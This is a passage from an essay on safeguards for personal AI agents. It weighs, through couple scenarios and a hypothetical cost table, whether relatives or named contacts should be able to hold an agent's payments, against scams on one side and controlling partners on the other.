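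The hardest decision is whether the principal can cancel the directive during a crisis. If cancellation takes effect immediately, the directive is useless when a principal in a manic episode feels confident enough to cancel it. If it never takes effect, a partner could coerce the principal into signing away control for good. One possible compromise is to delay cancellation by three days, as long as an independent person confirmed the principal's wishes in private when they wrote the directive and the protected functions always stay on. A coerced principal would still lose control of the agent for up to three days after cancelling.

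A directive also helps only in a crisis the principal has foreseen. A widower who has never seen himself as a likely victim of a romance scam will probably not have written one.

### One design tested on three couples

eSafety describes "abusability testing", which checks how easily an abuser could misuse a product. The following design is simple enough to test in this way on paper:

- Relatives have no power to suspend the agent by default. The principal can name a contact in a private call, and the permission lapses after 90 days unless the principal renews it.
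- The contact can hold payments to new payees for 12 hours, but can't read the agent's messages or give it instructions. The contact can't order another hold within a week unless a reviewer agrees.
- Anyone else can report a problem. The platform can then delay payments of more than $500 to a new payee for up to two hours while a reviewer phones the principal. It can do this only once a week for each agent unless there is new evidence.
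- Emergency calls, medication, contact with support services and $200 a day of spending always continue.
- The reviewer speaks to the principal privately and tells the relative only that the case is closed.
- Anyone can stop an agent from contacting them, without having to prove abuse.

#### An honest partner and a real scam

A husband has told his agent to send $3,000 an hour to a fake investment firm, up to $30,000. After the first payment, he tells his wife, who is his named contact, that the firm guarantees returns, and she orders a hold. The hold stops the remaining nine payments but lets the agent's other tasks continue.

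At 9:30 a reviewer phones him and explains that the firm isn't registered and that the receiving account belongs to a private individual. If he has doubts, the hold continues overnight and he loses only $3,000.

If he understands the warning and still insists, the reviewer releases the payments because the money is his, and he loses all $30,000. The design fails in this case. A longer compulsory hold might save him, though it would also let any suspicious partner block an adult's unusual but genuine choices.

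#### A controlling partner and an invented emergency

A wife is secretly leaving her husband, and her agent is due to pay a $2,000 deposit from her own account by 5 p.m. She once named him as a contact but let his permission lapse last month. At 4 p.m. he presses the stop button and sees a message asking him to call. He tells the platform that somebody has hacked her agent.

The platform delays the deposit without telling him about it. At 4:15 a reviewer reaches the wife at work, and she confirms the payment. The agent pays the deposit at 4:20, and he hears only that the case is closed. If she had needed a $40 taxi in the meantime, the agent could still have paid for it.

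If she doesn't answer the phone, the delay lasts until 6 p.m. and she may lose the flat. If he had made her renew his permission, he could have ordered a 12-hour hold. The reviewer might also think she is consenting freely when he has coached her on what to say. The design limits what a false report can do, but a determined partner who knows the deadline can still cause serious harm.

#### A victim stopping an abuser's agent

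A woman has received 150 messages overnight from her former partner's agent. She opens a link in one of them to the company that runs the agent, enters her phone number and email address, and confirms that they are hers with a code sent to each. This safeguard works only if agents' messages include such a link.

A woman asks a platform to stop her former partner's agent from contacting her, starting on Friday at 6 p.m., after she has moved. From then on, the platform diverts the agent's messages to a folder she can open if she needs evidence. It doesn't send her former partner a delivery error, and his agent continues to pay his rent and look after his father.

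He may still write to her himself, or use an agent on his own computer that no platform controls. An urgent message about their child could also go unread in the folder. She could name her mother to receive such messages, but then his agent might send the mother threats marked "urgent".

An abuser could also misuse this safeguard by using a victim's phone to block her friends' agents. The platform should therefore let her see and reverse the blocks from another device, although she might not notice them for some time.

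### Whether relatives should have the power by default

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that people often won't have prepared for a crisis. A widower may not have named his daughter as someone who can suspend his agent, and someone having a first manic episode may not have written a directive. If relatives could suspend the agent by default, they could at least gain some time.

The opposing view is that adults shouldn't have to opt out of a relative's control, especially when opting out could provoke an abuser. The choice depends on how much money the power would save and how much harm it would do. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 couples face a scam each year and that a hold by the partner would save $20,000 each time. Another 500 principals have a controlling partner who would misuse the power once a year, causing $5,000 in harm.

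Suppose principals must opt in, and 30 of the 100 scam victims have given their partner the power. The result then depends on how many controlling partners get it.

| Rule | Saved from scams | Harm from misuse | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every partner has the power | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Opt-in; 10% of controlling partners obtain it | $0.6 million | $0.25 million | +$0.35 million |
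| Opt-in; 80% of controlling partners obtain it | $0.6 million | $2.0 million | −$1.4 million |

An opt-in power can therefore be worse than a default one, because honest couples may not bother to opt in while controlling partners insist on it. On these figures, opt-in is better only if fewer than about 44% of controlling partners obtain the power. A platform that requires an opt-in but doesn't confirm consent privately may exclude honest couples rather than controlling partners.

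The figures also cover only money and give every misuse the same weight, although a hold that stops someone from leaving a violent partner could lead to that person's death. This risk is a good reason not to give relatives a general emergency power by default. They should still have a right to report a problem and obtain a short delay on a large payment that the principal can't easily reverse. A two-hour delay will not protect a widower who trusts the scammer more than the reviewer, or someone in a manic episode that lasts longer than the delay. A longer hold for these people requires either their own earlier instructions or a decision by someone with legal authority, and that decision may come after the money is gone.
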